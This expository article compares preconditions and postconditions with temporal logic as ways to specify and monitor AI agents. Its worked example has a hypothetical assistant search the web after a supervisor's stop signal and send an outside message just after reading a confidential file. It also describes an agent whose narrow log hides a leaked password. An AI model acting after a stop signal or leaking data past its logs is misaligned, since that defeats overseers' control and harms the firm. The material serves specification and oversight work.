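# Preconditions and postconditions versus temporal logic as languages for stating requirements on AI systems

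## Two kinds of program and three example requirements

In computer science, a specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, which people can use to judge its behavior. One well-established way to write specifications is with preconditions and postconditions, which relate a program's inputs to its outputs. Another is temporal logic, which describes a whole run of the program, including what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and in what order things must happen. Researchers developed both languages for ordinary software and now apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) collects example requirements for agents, drawing on both languages. One requirement is a condition on a tool's inputs and outputs. Another is that an agent may delete a resource only if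 the session has already established that the agent owns it.

### States, events and traces

A system's state at a given moment consists of the values of its variables and the point that execution has reached in the program. An event is something that happens, such as a request arriving or a message being sent. A trace is the sequence of states or events that one run of the system produces.

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Amir Pnueli, 1977) describes a system by a set S of states, an initial state s₀, and a relation R that links each state to its possible successors. An execution, or trace, is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which R permits every step. R may permit several successors to the same state, so one program usually has many traces. For example, when two programs run side by side and share memory, R allows either one to take the next step. Pnueli pointed out that the definition fits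 anything that changes in discrete steps, including programs that control robots and biological systems.

Some runs end and others do not. To treat both with the same mathematics, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses the standard device of repeating a finished run's final state forever. Every trace is then infinite, and a run that halts is one in which nothing changes after a certain point.

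They define a property as a set of such sequences. A program satisfies the property when every trace it can produce lies in the set. With Π for the property and P for the program, the condition is

Traces(P) ⊆ Π.

Manna and Pnueli (1990) give a small example in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*. Let the state be a single whole number x, and let Π be the set of traces on which x always increases. A trace that begins 0, 2, 3 and keeps rising belongs to Π, but one that begins 0, 2, 1 does not, whatever comes later. A program that starts at 0 and adds either 1 or 2 at each step has infinitely many traces, all of them in Π, so it satisfies the property. If the program also had a branch that subtracts 1, it would no longer satisfy the property, even if it took that branch only once in a billion steps.

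As the example shows, one possible bad trace is enough to violate a requirement under this definition, however rarely that trace occurs. Some requirements, though, do concern frequency. Barke and Murali give the example of a limit on the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe state. A set of acceptable traces can't express this limit by itself, because the limit depends on how likely the various traces are.

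Checking a program against a property means checking all of its traces, and there may be infinitely many. Checking one recorded run, or monitoring, is much easier. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler describes full verification as checking whether the program's set of traces lies inside the set that satisfies the property, and monitoring as checking whether a single trace belongs to that second set. Monitoring needs no model of the system and works on any black box that leaves a record, but finding that one trace satisfies the property doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

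A specification usually lists several properties, and a program meets it when the program's traces lie in every property's set. Manna and Pnueli like this style because it lets people add or drop a requirement without redesigning the rest. They also warn that it is easy to list too few properties. In their example, two processes share a resource. If the specification requires only that they never use the resource at the same time, a program in which neither process ever gets the resource satisfies it.

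### From programs that halt to programs that keep running

Pnueli opened his 1977 paper by complaining that the classical work on program correctness, in which he included that of Zohar Manna, Tony Hoare and Susan Owicki, dealt with what he called functional programs. Such a program starts, computes and finishes, and it is correct if it has computed the right function of its inputs by the end. The Hoare triple, which pairs a program with a condition before it runs and a condition after, suits these programs. Operating systems and real-time programs are different because for them, Pnueli wrote, "halting is rather an abnormal situation." He granted that a few people had recently begun to work on programs that run forever.

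For an operating system, which has no final result, Pnueli's main suggestion was that correctness means responding correctly to every request that arrives. He also sketched a fairness requirement, under which if user A asks for a resource and user B asks for it later, A must eventually get it and B must not get it in the meantime. Stating this requirement involves four moments in the run rather than a final output: the two requests, the grant to A, and any moment in between at which B might have been given the resource.

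The two kinds of program got their usual names eight years later. Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, used "reactive" for a broad class of systems whose behavior was especially hard to describe. Harel recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* that Pnueli proposed the word on a plane trip, after Harel complained that such systems had no name. A transformational system takes an input, computes and returns an output, and stops, while a reactive system keeps interacting with its surroundings and need not stop.

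*Reactive and Synchronous Reactive Programming* (Ngo, 2016) illustrates the distinction with a compiler and an operating system. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Its correctness depends only on how the instructions relate to the code, so two compilers that work through the code in different orders but produce the same instructions are equally correct. An operating system has to answer requests as they come and keep users out of each other's files for as long as the machine is on, so it has no single input and final output to compare.

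Harel (1987) argued in *Statecharts* that a relation between input and output is usually enough to specify a transformational system, whereas the behavior of a reactive system is a set of allowed sequences of events, conditions and actions, sometimes with timing constraints. In his 1997 Turing Award lecture, Pnueli likewise described a transformational system as a black box with an input and an output, and said that a reactive system must be specified and verified through its behaviors. Emerson (2010) reproduces the lecture slides in *Time for Time*.

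Harel had met this in practice in the early 1980s, as a consultant to engineers who were designing the electronics of a fighter aircraft. The radar specialists could answer a transformational question by giving him the exact algorithm that measured the distance to a target. Then he asked what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button on the stick. The engineers looked it up in a two-volume specification, with 900 or 1,000 pages in each volume. When he asked whether the answer still held if a missile had locked on to a ground target, they said it didn't, because a clause in the other volume covered that case. By the fifth or sixth question the engineers were often unsure and telephoned the customer, and by the eighth or ninth the customer often had no answer either. The button's effect depended on everything that had happened before, and nobody had described that dependence in one place.

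Whether a program is transformational or reactive depends partly on the system and partly on where one draws its boundary. Manna and Pnueli observe that when a program's parts run at the same time, each part is reactive, whatever the purpose of the whole, because one has to study it through its exchanges with the other parts. A compiler split into cooperating processes is thus transformational as a whole, though each process is reactive. Maler notes that Harel and Pnueli coined the term "reactive" against the background of a theory of computation that dealt with programs mapping fixed inputs to fixed outputs. The term distinguishes very little in control engineering, where every system responds to its surroundings by definition.

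### An AI assistant, seen both ways

Suppose a small firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can search the web, read files on the firm's drive and send messages. A supervisor can issue a stop signal at any time. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes a text and produces a continuation.

One call to the model is transformational because it takes in a text, returns a text, and ends. If the input contains a question and the output contains an answer, one can ask whether the answer is right without knowing what else the system did.

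The assistant that the staff use is a loop around such calls. A controlling program passes the model a text that includes the user's request and a list of the available tools. If the model's output names a tool, the controlling program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The accumulated text, known as the context, serves as the assistant's working memory. Requests, files and search results keep arriving, the stop signal may come between any two steps, and a session can go on for days. Viewed as a loop, the assistant is reactive, although every call inside it is transformational. Barke and Murali likewise consider agents closer to systems software, such as operating systems, because an agent's computation is often best understood as an open-ended process made of individual steps.

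A language model normally assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and draws one at random, so the same request can lead to many different traces. The definitions still apply, because Pnueli's relation R already permits several successors, but they become hard to satisfy. Unless the software cuts off the unlikely choices, hardly any text has a probability of exactly zero, so a bare model can produce a trace that violates almost any requirement. Much of the enforcement therefore has to happen in the loop. If the controlling program blocks every message to an outside address, no trace of the whole assistant contains such a message sent through that tool, whatever the model writes. Barke and Murali compare random sampling to a thread scheduler, which decides which of several running tasks goes next. Programmers have long made software behave predictably by limiting what schedulers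 may do, without making them deterministic.

### Three requirements and one trace

The firm has three requirements for the assistant.

The assistant must answer correctly. When a user asks a question and the assistant returns an answer, the answer is right.

The assistant must never exfiltrate data, which means that no information from the firm's confidential files may reach anyone outside the firm. Messages are the obvious route, but web searches can also leak information. If the assistant searches for paper cheaper than four dollars a ream, the search company could learn what the firm pays now.

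The assistant must defer to shutdown. It must stop acting once the stop signal arrives, and it must do nothing beforehand to prevent the signal from arriving or taking effect.

Barke and Murali describe requirements of this kind as typical of the existing literature on agent reliability. Their examples include conditions on what a tool returns, a ban on external messages that derive from confidential sources, and a ban on using a capability after someone has revoked it.

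The following trace records one short session, with the event at each step and part of the state that results.

| Step | Event | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | A user asks for the total of the March invoices. | Running; no files in context |
| 2 | read(march) | The assistant reads an ordinary file that lists invoices of 120, 80 and 250 dollars. | Running; march in context |
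| 3 | answer(450) | The assistant returns the answer "450 dollars". | Running; march in context |
| 4 | request | The user asks it to arrange a Tuesday delivery with the paper supplier, find a cheaper supplier and report back. | Running; march in context |
| 5 | read(suppliers) | The assistant reads a confidential file that holds suppliers' addresses and the prices the firm has negotiated. | Running; march and suppliers in context |
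| 6 | send(supplier) | The assistant sends the supplier, who is outside the firm, the message "Please deliver on Tuesday". | Running; march and suppliers in context |
| 7 | stop | The supervisor issues the stop signal. | Signal received; both files in context |
| 8 | search | The assistant searches the web for "office paper suppliers". | Signal received; both files in context |
| 9 | halt | The assistant halts. | Halted; this state repeats forever |

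The answer at step 3 is correct, since 120, 80 and 250 make 450. The assistant never produces the report requested at step 4, because the stop signal came first. Whether that is a fault depends on how the firm words its requirement. At step 6 a message leaves the firm just after a confidential file has entered the context. The message reveals no prices, but the sequence of event names would be the same if it had quoted all of them. At step 8 the assistant acts once more after the stop signal, so the trace violates a requirement to halt at once but satisfies a requirement to halt eventually.

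These judgments depend on what the table records. Barke and Murali describe an agent that has a rule about which emails to answer and a log that records only when it reads or sends email. The agent reads an email, leaks a password and sends a proper reply. The log contains only the reading and the reply, so the rule holds. Similarly, if the log of the firm's assistant left out search events, step 8 would be missing and the assistant would appear to have halted as soon as the signal came.

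Even with a fixed list of event types, one run may yield more than one trace. Barke and Murali consider an agent that acquires a resource and then hands the work to a sub-agent, under a rule that nobody may acquire the resource twice without a release in between. A faithful log of the run can record the first agent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. Only the first log satisfies the rule.

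## Preconditions and postconditions

The standard notation for a requirement on inputs and outputs comes from two papers of the late 1960s. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) worked with flowcharts, where boxes represent instructions and arrows show the order of execution. He attached a logical condition to each arrow and required a proof for each box that if the condition on the incoming arrow is true when execution enters, the condition on the outgoing arrow is true when it leaves. If every box has such a proof and the program starts with its first condition true, its last condition will be true if the program finishes. Alan Turing had proposed something similar in a 1949 talk (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*).

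Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts. He credited Floyd with most of the substance. His paper supplied a notation and a few rules for building proofs line by line.

### The triple and its rules

A Hoare triple has the form {P} S {Q}, where S is a program, P is a condition called the precondition, and Q is a condition called the postcondition. It means that if P holds before S runs and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is a true triple, where ":=" sets the variable on its left to the value on its right.

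This reading is called partial correctness, which means that every result S returns is right, but S need not return one. Total correctness also requires S to finish whenever it starts with P true. This adds a liveness property (S eventually returns a result) to a safety property (no result is wrong).

Hoare's system has one axiom, for assignments, and rules for the other ways of building a program. In the table, P[x := t] means the condition P with x replaced by t, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

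| Rule | Given | One may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | nothing | {P[x := t]} x := t {P} |
| Sequence | {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} | {P} S₁; S₂ {Q} |
| Consequence | P → P₁, {P₁} S {Q₁} and Q₁ → Q | {P} S {Q} |
| Loop | {P ∧ B} S {P} | {P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B} |

The assignment axiom works backwards. Whatever should be true of x after the assignment x := t must be true of t before it. If x ≤ 10 is to hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold beforehand.

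The consequence rule allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition than the ones already proved.

In the loop rule, P is the loop invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. If P is true at the start, it is still true after any number of passes, including none. The loop stops only when its test B is false, so at the end P is true and B is false.

### A division program

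Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the variables are nonnegative integers.

```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;
    q := q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, the program passes through these values:

| Passes completed | r | q | r + y·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
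| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes, which suggests the invariant x = r + y·q. The proof has three parts.

First, the invariant must hold when the loop begins. Working backwards from x = r + y·q through q := 0 gives x = r + y·0, and working back through r := x gives x = x + y·0. That is always true, so the first two lines establish the invariant from any starting state:

{true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q}.

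Next, each pass must preserve the invariant. Working backwards through q := q + 1 gives x = r + y·(q + 1), and then through r := r − y gives x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1). When y ≤ r, which the loop's test guarantees, this simplifies to x = r + y·q. So if the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards.

Finally, the loop rule adds that the test is false at the end, so r < y, and the sequence rule joins the two pieces:

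{true} the whole program {x = r + y·q ∧ r < y}.

Most of this is mechanical substitution. Finding the invariant isn't, and the proof can't start without it.

### Proving that a program halts

The precondition "true" allows y to be 0, even though division by 0 is undefined. When y is 0, the test 0 ≤ r always succeeds, each pass subtracts 0, and the program runs forever. The triple is still correct because it applies only to runs that finish.

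Hoare knew that his rules couldn't be used to prove that a program halts, but this didn't trouble him much. A program can also fail to finish because it runs out of storage or produces a number too large for the machine, which depends on the computer. Infinite loops aside, he thought it was probably better to prove that any result would be correct and let the machine warn the user when it had to abandon a run.

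Floyd had already described how to prove halting by finding a quantity that every step decreases and that can't decrease forever. The simplest example is a whole number that never falls below zero. Later researchers built this method into the loop rule. As Apt and Olderog present it, the rule needs an expression t, called the termination function, and further proofs that each pass makes t smaller and that the invariant implies t ≥ 0.

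For the division program, t is just r. One strengthens the precondition to y > 0 and the invariant to

r ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q.

Each pass now reduces r by at least 1, and r can't go below 0, so the loop must end. With the precondition y > 0, the program is totally correct.

### Weakest preconditions

In the division example, y > 0 rules out exactly the inputs on which the program fails. A precondition such as y > 100 would also make the triple true, but it would exclude many inputs that work. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) defines the least restrictive precondition, called the weakest precondition wp(S, Q). It holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to halt with Q true. A triple {P} S {Q} is totally correct when P implies wp(S, Q).

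Dijkstra computed one for a program meant to set m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition is

Q: (m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y.

Could the single instruction m := x do the job? For an assignment, the weakest precondition comes from the same substitution as in Hoare's axiom, so one writes x in place of m:

wp(m := x, Q) = (x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y.

The first two parts are always true, so m := x is correct exactly when x ≥ y. By the same calculation, m := y is correct exactly when y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions always holds, so a program that checks them and runs an instruction whose condition holds is correct for all inputs. Dijkstra wanted programmers to derive programs from postconditions in this way, instead of writing a program first and proving it correct afterwards.

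When x = y, both conditions hold, and Dijkstra allowed either instruction to run. His definition covers such programs because it requires every permitted execution to end with Q true.

### What a triple discards

Apt and Olderog define the meaning of a program S by the final states it can reach from each starting state. Under partial correctness, {P} S {Q} means that whenever the starting state satisfies P, every final state S can reach from it satisfies Q. Whether a triple holds therefore depends only on the starting and final states of the program's traces. Two programs that can reach the same final states from each starting state satisfy the same triples, even if one of them writes x to a shared file halfway through and erases it before finishing.

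A run that never ends has no final state, so it can't violate a partial-correctness triple. It follows that a program that never halts satisfies all of them. One can derive this from Hoare's own rules. Take the program

while true do x := x.

For the loop while true do x := x, the assignment axiom gives {true} x := x {true}, so "true" is an invariant. The loop rule then gives the postcondition true ∧ ¬true, which is false. Since a false statement implies every statement, the consequence rule gives {true} while true do x := x {Q} for any Q. Similarly, an assistant that never replied would satisfy "every answer it returns is right". Total correctness excludes such programs because it requires them to halt. This loop never halts from any starting state, so its weakest precondition is false for every Q.

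Another gap concerns the inputs. The postcondition describes the final state, and the program may have changed its inputs by then. Apt and Olderog give the example {true} S {z = x + y}, which looks like a specification of addition. A program that sets x, y and z to 0 satisfies it. Hoare's triple for division has the same weakness, because a program that sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 satisfies it too. The usual remedy is to give the initial values names that the program can't touch:

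{x = x₀ ∧ y = y₀} S {x = x₀ ∧ y = y₀ ∧ z = x₀ + y₀}.

Now S has to leave x and y alone and put their sum in z.

### Contracts between components

A triple doesn't describe how a program does its work, so one can use a component without reading its code. By the sequence rule, two components can be joined if the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second and nothing else changes the state in between. By the consequence rule, a component that requires less and guarantees more can replace one that satisfies {P} S {Q}, provided that P implies the new component's precondition and its postcondition implies Q.

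In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) turned this into a method for building software. He compared one piece of code calling another to a client hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 10 kilograms, the courier owes the client nothing. The courier may pass the job to a subcontractor who takes heavier packages or delivers faster, but not to one who takes only lighter packages or needs six hours.

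Contracts also show which code is at fault. A false precondition means a bug in the calling code, and a false postcondition means a bug in the component. Meyer therefore opposed the common advice to have every component check everything, arguing that redundant checks add code and therefore bugs. Eiffel, the programming language he designed, can still check contracts while a program runs, mainly to find mistakes. By default it checks only preconditions. Meyer reasoned that a published library has usually been debugged, but the new code that calls it probably hasn't.

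Matching each operation's contract isn't always enough to make a replacement safe. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, Liskov and Wing (1994) considered data shared by several users, such as a collection with a fixed maximum size. If a replacement keeps the same operations and contracts but adds an operation that changes the maximum, a user who knows only the old version may find that the limit has changed. Liskov and Wing therefore required replacements to also satisfy conditions relating earlier states to later ones, such as "the maximum never changes".

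### Checking an agent's tool calls

An AI agent that uses tools is like Meyer's new code. The tools are often ordinary, well-tested programs, but the language model calling them may request a file that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens with coding agents, which read, edit and run software. It treated each call as having preconditions, such as "this file exists" or "this package contains this function", and counted a call as bad if any of them was false just before the call ran.

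They examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model repairs bugs in Python projects. Of the 120,801 calls, 9,595 (about 8%) were bad. Bad calls occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Part of that difference arises because the failed runs were nearly twice as long, which gave them more chances to go wrong. About 8.2% of calls were bad in failed runs, compared with 6.2% in successful ones. Over 85% of the bad calls involved wrong assumptions about files or about what Python packages contain. Agents that recovered from a bad command typically needed three more steps to do so.

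The program StateMirror tries to catch an agent's calls whose preconditions don't hold before they run. It works out a call's preconditions from the text of the command and any Python code it would run, then checks them in the agent's workspace without changing anything. In one case, a script tried to import `DVC` from the package `dvc`. The package existed but contained nothing by that name, so StateMirror flagged the call. If it can't determine whether a precondition holds, it lets the call through.

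Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 calls that human experts had labelled, of which 1,401 were bad. It caught 1,011 of the bad calls and raised 64 false alarms, usually within a few milliseconds. Three language models that judged the same calls from a description of the workspace each caught between 624 and 759, with 185 to 427 false alarms, and typically took about 15 seconds a call. Most of StateMirror's misses (288 of 390) came from the stage that works out a call's preconditions, before it had checked anything.

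When agents were warned about a bad call and allowed to try again, they corrected 95 of 100 such calls. In another experiment on 79 tasks, Shan and colleagues replayed each run up to a bad call and then let StateMirror block such calls for the rest of the task. With blocking, the agents took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. They solved 48 of the 79 tasks, the same number as without blocking. A call whose precondition is true can run, but it may still be the wrong call to make. The live tests covered only Python bug-fixing, so the savings may not carry over to other work.

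### Learning contracts from evidence

StateMirror can derive many preconditions from a command because files and Python packages follow fixed rules. For a calendar or email tool, someone usually has to write the contract. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) asked whether language models could write these contracts. Each contract lists the facts a tool needs before it runs, the facts it makes available afterwards, a risk level and sometimes a cost. For instance, a tool that updates a calendar event needs the event's identifier.

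Researchers made up 100 tools, wrote correct contracts for all of them, and had language models infer the contracts from different kinds of evidence. Contracts inferred from documentation scored on average 1.00 for preconditions and 0.77 for effects, where 1 is a perfect match. For example, the documentation might mention that a calendar search returns a list of events without making clear that it also supplies the identifier that the update tool needs. In Hoare's terms, the search tool's stated postcondition doesn't imply the update tool's precondition, so the sequence rule can't join them.

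Such gaps matter when software uses the contracts to plan. Babu and Iyer used a filter that determines from the contracts which tool a task needs next and shows the agent only that tool. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred from documentation, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps. With contracts inferred from records of the facts known before and after each tool call, it showed the right tool every time.

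They then ran four language models on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The models succeeded 77.5% of the time when they could see all 100 tools, 99.0% with the filter and handwritten contracts, and 98.0% with contracts inferred from both documentation and records. The inferred contracts also cut the average number of tokens per task from 26,172 to 2,528. With only one tool visible, though, the models had little left to decide, so much of the improvement came from using the contracts, rather than the models, to plan.

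The tools were imaginary, their results were simulated, and the records came mostly from successful runs in the same set of tasks, all of which makes learning contracts easier than it would be with real software. Hoare's rules establish a postcondition for every run that starts with the precondition true and finishes, whereas a contract inferred from records describes only what happened in the recorded runs, and the tool may have effects that none of them revealed. Babu and Iyer therefore recommend that people review the inferred contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

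## Temporal logic

A Hoare triple has one condition for before the program runs and one for after it finishes. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so a formula can also describe what happens in between, or a run that never finishes.

Vardi's *From Church and Prior to PSL* traces these operators to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who was interested in free will and in whether a god could know the future. In the 1950s Prior devised a logic with one operator for "sometime in the future" and another for "sometime in the past", both relative to an unstated "now". Pnueli's 1977 paper applied a logic of this kind to programs.

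### Formulas and their meanings

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single traces. Its smallest formulas are atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts about a state or event, such as "a message was sent". If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are

¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, X φ and φ U ψ.

"Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are abbreviations built from ¬ and ∧, as in ordinary logic.

A formula is true or false at a position in an infinite trace, and that position serves as "now". An atomic proposition holds at position i if it is true in the state at that position.

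| Formula | Name | Holds at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at some position j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ holds at every position j ≥ i |
| φ W ψ | until, or forever | φ U ψ holds or G φ holds |

Only X and U are needed as basic operators. F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when it is never false. The present counts as part of the future, so F φ is true if φ is true now.

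A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position. A system satisfies it if all the system's traces do.

### Formulas on the assistant's trace

On the assistant's nine-step trace, with positions numbered from 1 to match the steps, these propositions are true:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9, 10, 11, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | request | read | answer | request | read | send | stop | search | halted |

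The formula F answer holds at position 1 because the assistant answers at position 3. It no longer holds at position 4 because the assistant gives no answer from then on.

We evaluate G(request → F answer) from the inside out. F answer is true at positions 1 to 3 and false from 4 onwards. The implication is true at position 1, where the request is later answered, and at positions 2 and 3, where there is no request. It is false at position 4, where there is a request but no later answer. The whole formula is therefore false, because G requires the implication to be true at every position.

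Whether the assistant obeyed the stop signal depends on the operator used in the requirement. The signal comes at position 7, the assistant searches the web at position 8, and it halts at position 9. This satisfies G(stop → F halted), which requires the assistant to halt eventually, but violates G(stop → X halted), which requires it to halt at the next position.

U and W can differ when the awaited event never comes. Suppose the firm wants no files deleted until a supervisor approves, and the trace contains no deletions and no approvals. The formula ¬delete W approve is true because the assistant never deletes anything, but ¬delete U approve is false because U requires the approval to arrive eventually.

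The order of operators also matters. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, so every position in the trace is followed by a later one where p holds. FG p means that p holds forever from some position on. Both GF halted and FG halted are true here, and the two forms agree on any trace that ends by repeating one state forever. They can differ on runs that keep changing. If the assistant stayed on and alternated forever between working and idling, GF idle would be true and FG idle would be false.

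### Requirements whose trigger never occurs

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. If the assistant never deletes a file in a trace, that trace therefore satisfies G(delete → F report), which requires the assistant to eventually report every deletion. The trace also satisfies G(delete → G ¬report), which forbids any report from the moment of a deletion onward. Only a trace without deletions can satisfy both formulas.

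If nobody sends the stop signal during a session, G(stop → X halted) is true even if the assistant has no code for handling the signal. A tester can also check F stop to find out whether a passing trace exercised the requirement. Adding F stop to the requirement itself would be a mistake, because every session would then need a stop signal.

### Operators for the past

Some requirements are easier to state in terms of the past. Y φ ("yesterday") holds if φ held at the previous position, and O φ ("once") holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier position. φ S ψ ("since") holds if ψ held at some position, now or earlier, and φ has held at every position after it, up to and including now.

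*The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* (Vardi, 2025) gives the example requirement that every message received must have been sent earlier, written G(received → O sent). The rule that an agent may delete a resource only after the session has established ownership has the same form, G(delete → O owned). On the assistant's trace, G(search → O request) is true. G(search → ¬O stop), which bans searches after the stop signal, is false at position 8.

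Past operators don't increase what LTL can express about whole traces. The ownership rule, for instance, is equivalent to ¬delete W owned, which uses only future operators. But some formulas become exponentially longer without past operators. Vardi adds that industrial languages have nevertheless avoided past operators because they are hard to implement. When a program depends on past events, it usually keeps a record of them anyway, and a formula can refer to that record instead.

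### Invariance and eventuality

Pnueli classified requirements by the number of moments needed to state them. An invariance, written G p in LTL, needs one because it requires p to hold at every time t. An eventuality, written G(p → F q), needs two because it requires that for every time t₁ at which p holds, there is a time t₂ ≥ t₁ at which q holds. These forms are the simplest examples of safety and liveness properties, respectively.

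Many familiar requirements are invariances. Partial correctness is one, because it means that whenever the program is at its exit, the result is right. Others are that a program never divides by zero and that two processes never use a shared resource at once. Manna and Pnueli (1979), in *The Modal Logic of Programs*, give the example of a program that prints prime numbers. Whenever the program reaches a print instruction, the number it is about to print must be prime. This requirement applies even if the program prints forever and so has no final output to check.

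Total correctness is an eventuality, meaning that if a program is at its first instruction with acceptable inputs, it will later reach its exit with the right result. Pnueli saw that the same form suits an operating system. A halting program normally executes its first instruction once, so the requirement applies once. An operating system keeps receiving requests, and the G in G(request → F grant) means that each one must eventually be granted.

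It does leave a good deal open. It sets no deadline, so a grant may come after any finite delay. One grant can also satisfy the formula for several earlier requests, unless the propositions record which request each grant answers. Pnueli set aside the question of whether a system responds in ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and he also left out his own example of fairness between users A and B, which mentions four moments. His 1977 logic had F and G but not U. With U, one can write a somewhat stricter version of that example:

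G(request_A → (¬grant_B U grant_A)).

Once A has asked, B gets nothing until A has been served, even if B asked first.

### When the session ends

The definitions so far assume infinite traces, but logs are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi observe in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that AI researchers often used LTL for finite sequences of actions with little discussion of what this changes. They study LTLf, which has the same formulas as LTL but is interpreted on finite traces. In LTLf, F φ means that φ holds at some position from the current one to the last, and G φ means that φ holds at every such position. X φ requires a next position, so it is false at the last position whatever φ is.

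"Eventually" thus becomes "before the session ends". On an infinite trace, a missing answer at step 4 might still arrive at step 4,000, and no finite log could refute F answer. In LTLf, the end of the log settles the matter. If one evaluates G(request → F answer) on longer and longer pieces of the assistant's log, its value changes twice:

| Log ends after step | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | false | The first request has no answer. |
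| 3 | true | The answer has arrived. |
| 4 to 9 | false | The second request has no answer. |

The point where a session ends is therefore part of the requirement. If the firm starts a new log at midnight, a request that arrives at 11:59 p.m. and gets an answer at 12:01 a.m. counts as a violation.

If the log ends at step 7, just as the stop signal arrives, G(stop → X halted) is false because there is no next position where the assistant could have halted. A firm that doesn't want to count this as a fault can write G(stop → (Last ∨ X halted)), where Last is short for ¬X true and holds only at the final position.

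De Giacomo and Vardi show that GF p and FG p are equivalent on finite traces, since both are true exactly when p holds at the last position. If p means "the assistant is idle", an assistant that alternates between working and idling would satisfy both if its log ended while it was idle. G(request → F answer) remains useful because its F applies only at positions where there is a request.

### Counting steps

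In 1968 Hans Kamp proved that temporal logic with "until" and "since" can express exactly the properties of a trace that can be stated using "for every position", "for some position" and "earlier than". LTL, which has only future operators, can express the same properties of whole traces. Some researchers therefore called such logics expressively complete. In *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, Wolper (1983) considered the name a poor choice because LTL can't express the simple requirement "p holds at every even position".

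Wolper numbered positions from 0, so his even positions are the first, third, fifth and so on. The obvious attempt is

p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p).

This makes p alternate between true and false, so it rejects a trace on which p is always true, although that trace meets the requirement.

Wolper proved that every other attempt fails too. For each number i, consider the trace on which p is true at the first i positions, false at the next one, and true ever after. He showed that a formula containing n copies of X has the same truth value on every such trace with i greater than n. Evaluating X φ moves one position forward, which turns the trace for i into the trace for i − 1 and uses up one X. For G φ, a longer trace only adds positions at the front, and φ already has the same value at all of them. But the requirement switches between true and false each time i grows by 1, because the false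 position alternates between even and odd places, so no formula can match it.

LTL therefore can't express the requirement that the assistant check for the stop signal at every tenth step, with checks at other steps optional. It can express "check at least once in any ten steps in a row", which would probably serve the firm just as well. If the system keeps a counter that marks every tenth step, LTL can also express the exact requirement as G(marked → check).

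In the late 1990s, Vardi helped Intel choose a language for specifying chip designs. The team concluded that LTL wasn't expressive enough, because it couldn't express many properties that Intel's existing language could. Their new language, ForSpec, added regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences such as "p, then anything, repeated". The industrial standard PSL later adopted ForSpec's main features.

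### Possible futures

LTL also can't express what could happen, because a trace contains only what did happen. De Giacomo and Vardi note that a linear formula can require that an action occur only when its precondition holds, but can't state that the action is possible whenever its precondition holds.

In a 1958 letter to Prior, Saul Kripke wrote that if the future is open, each moment has several possible next moments, and time has the form of a tree instead of a line. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, describes such trees. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking Lecture #10*, defines CTL by pairing every temporal operator with a quantifier over paths, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). AF p means that p is inevitable, and EF p means that p is possible. CTL formulas are true or false at states of a system because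 a state, unlike a position in a single trace, has many futures.

The formula AG EF halted means that from every state the assistant can reach, some continuation leads to a halt. GF halted instead requires every run to halt. An assistant that works forever but could halt at any step satisfies AG EF halted but violates GF halted.

Katoen proves by contradiction that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF p. The proof uses a system with two states, working and halted. From working, the system can either keep working or halt, and once halted it stays halted, so it satisfies AG EF halted. If some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF halted, all the system's traces would satisfy φ. Removing the halted state leaves a system that can only work forever. Its one trace was also a trace of the original system, so the new system still satisfies φ. But it can't halt, so it doesn't satisfy AG EF halted,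 which contradicts the equivalence.

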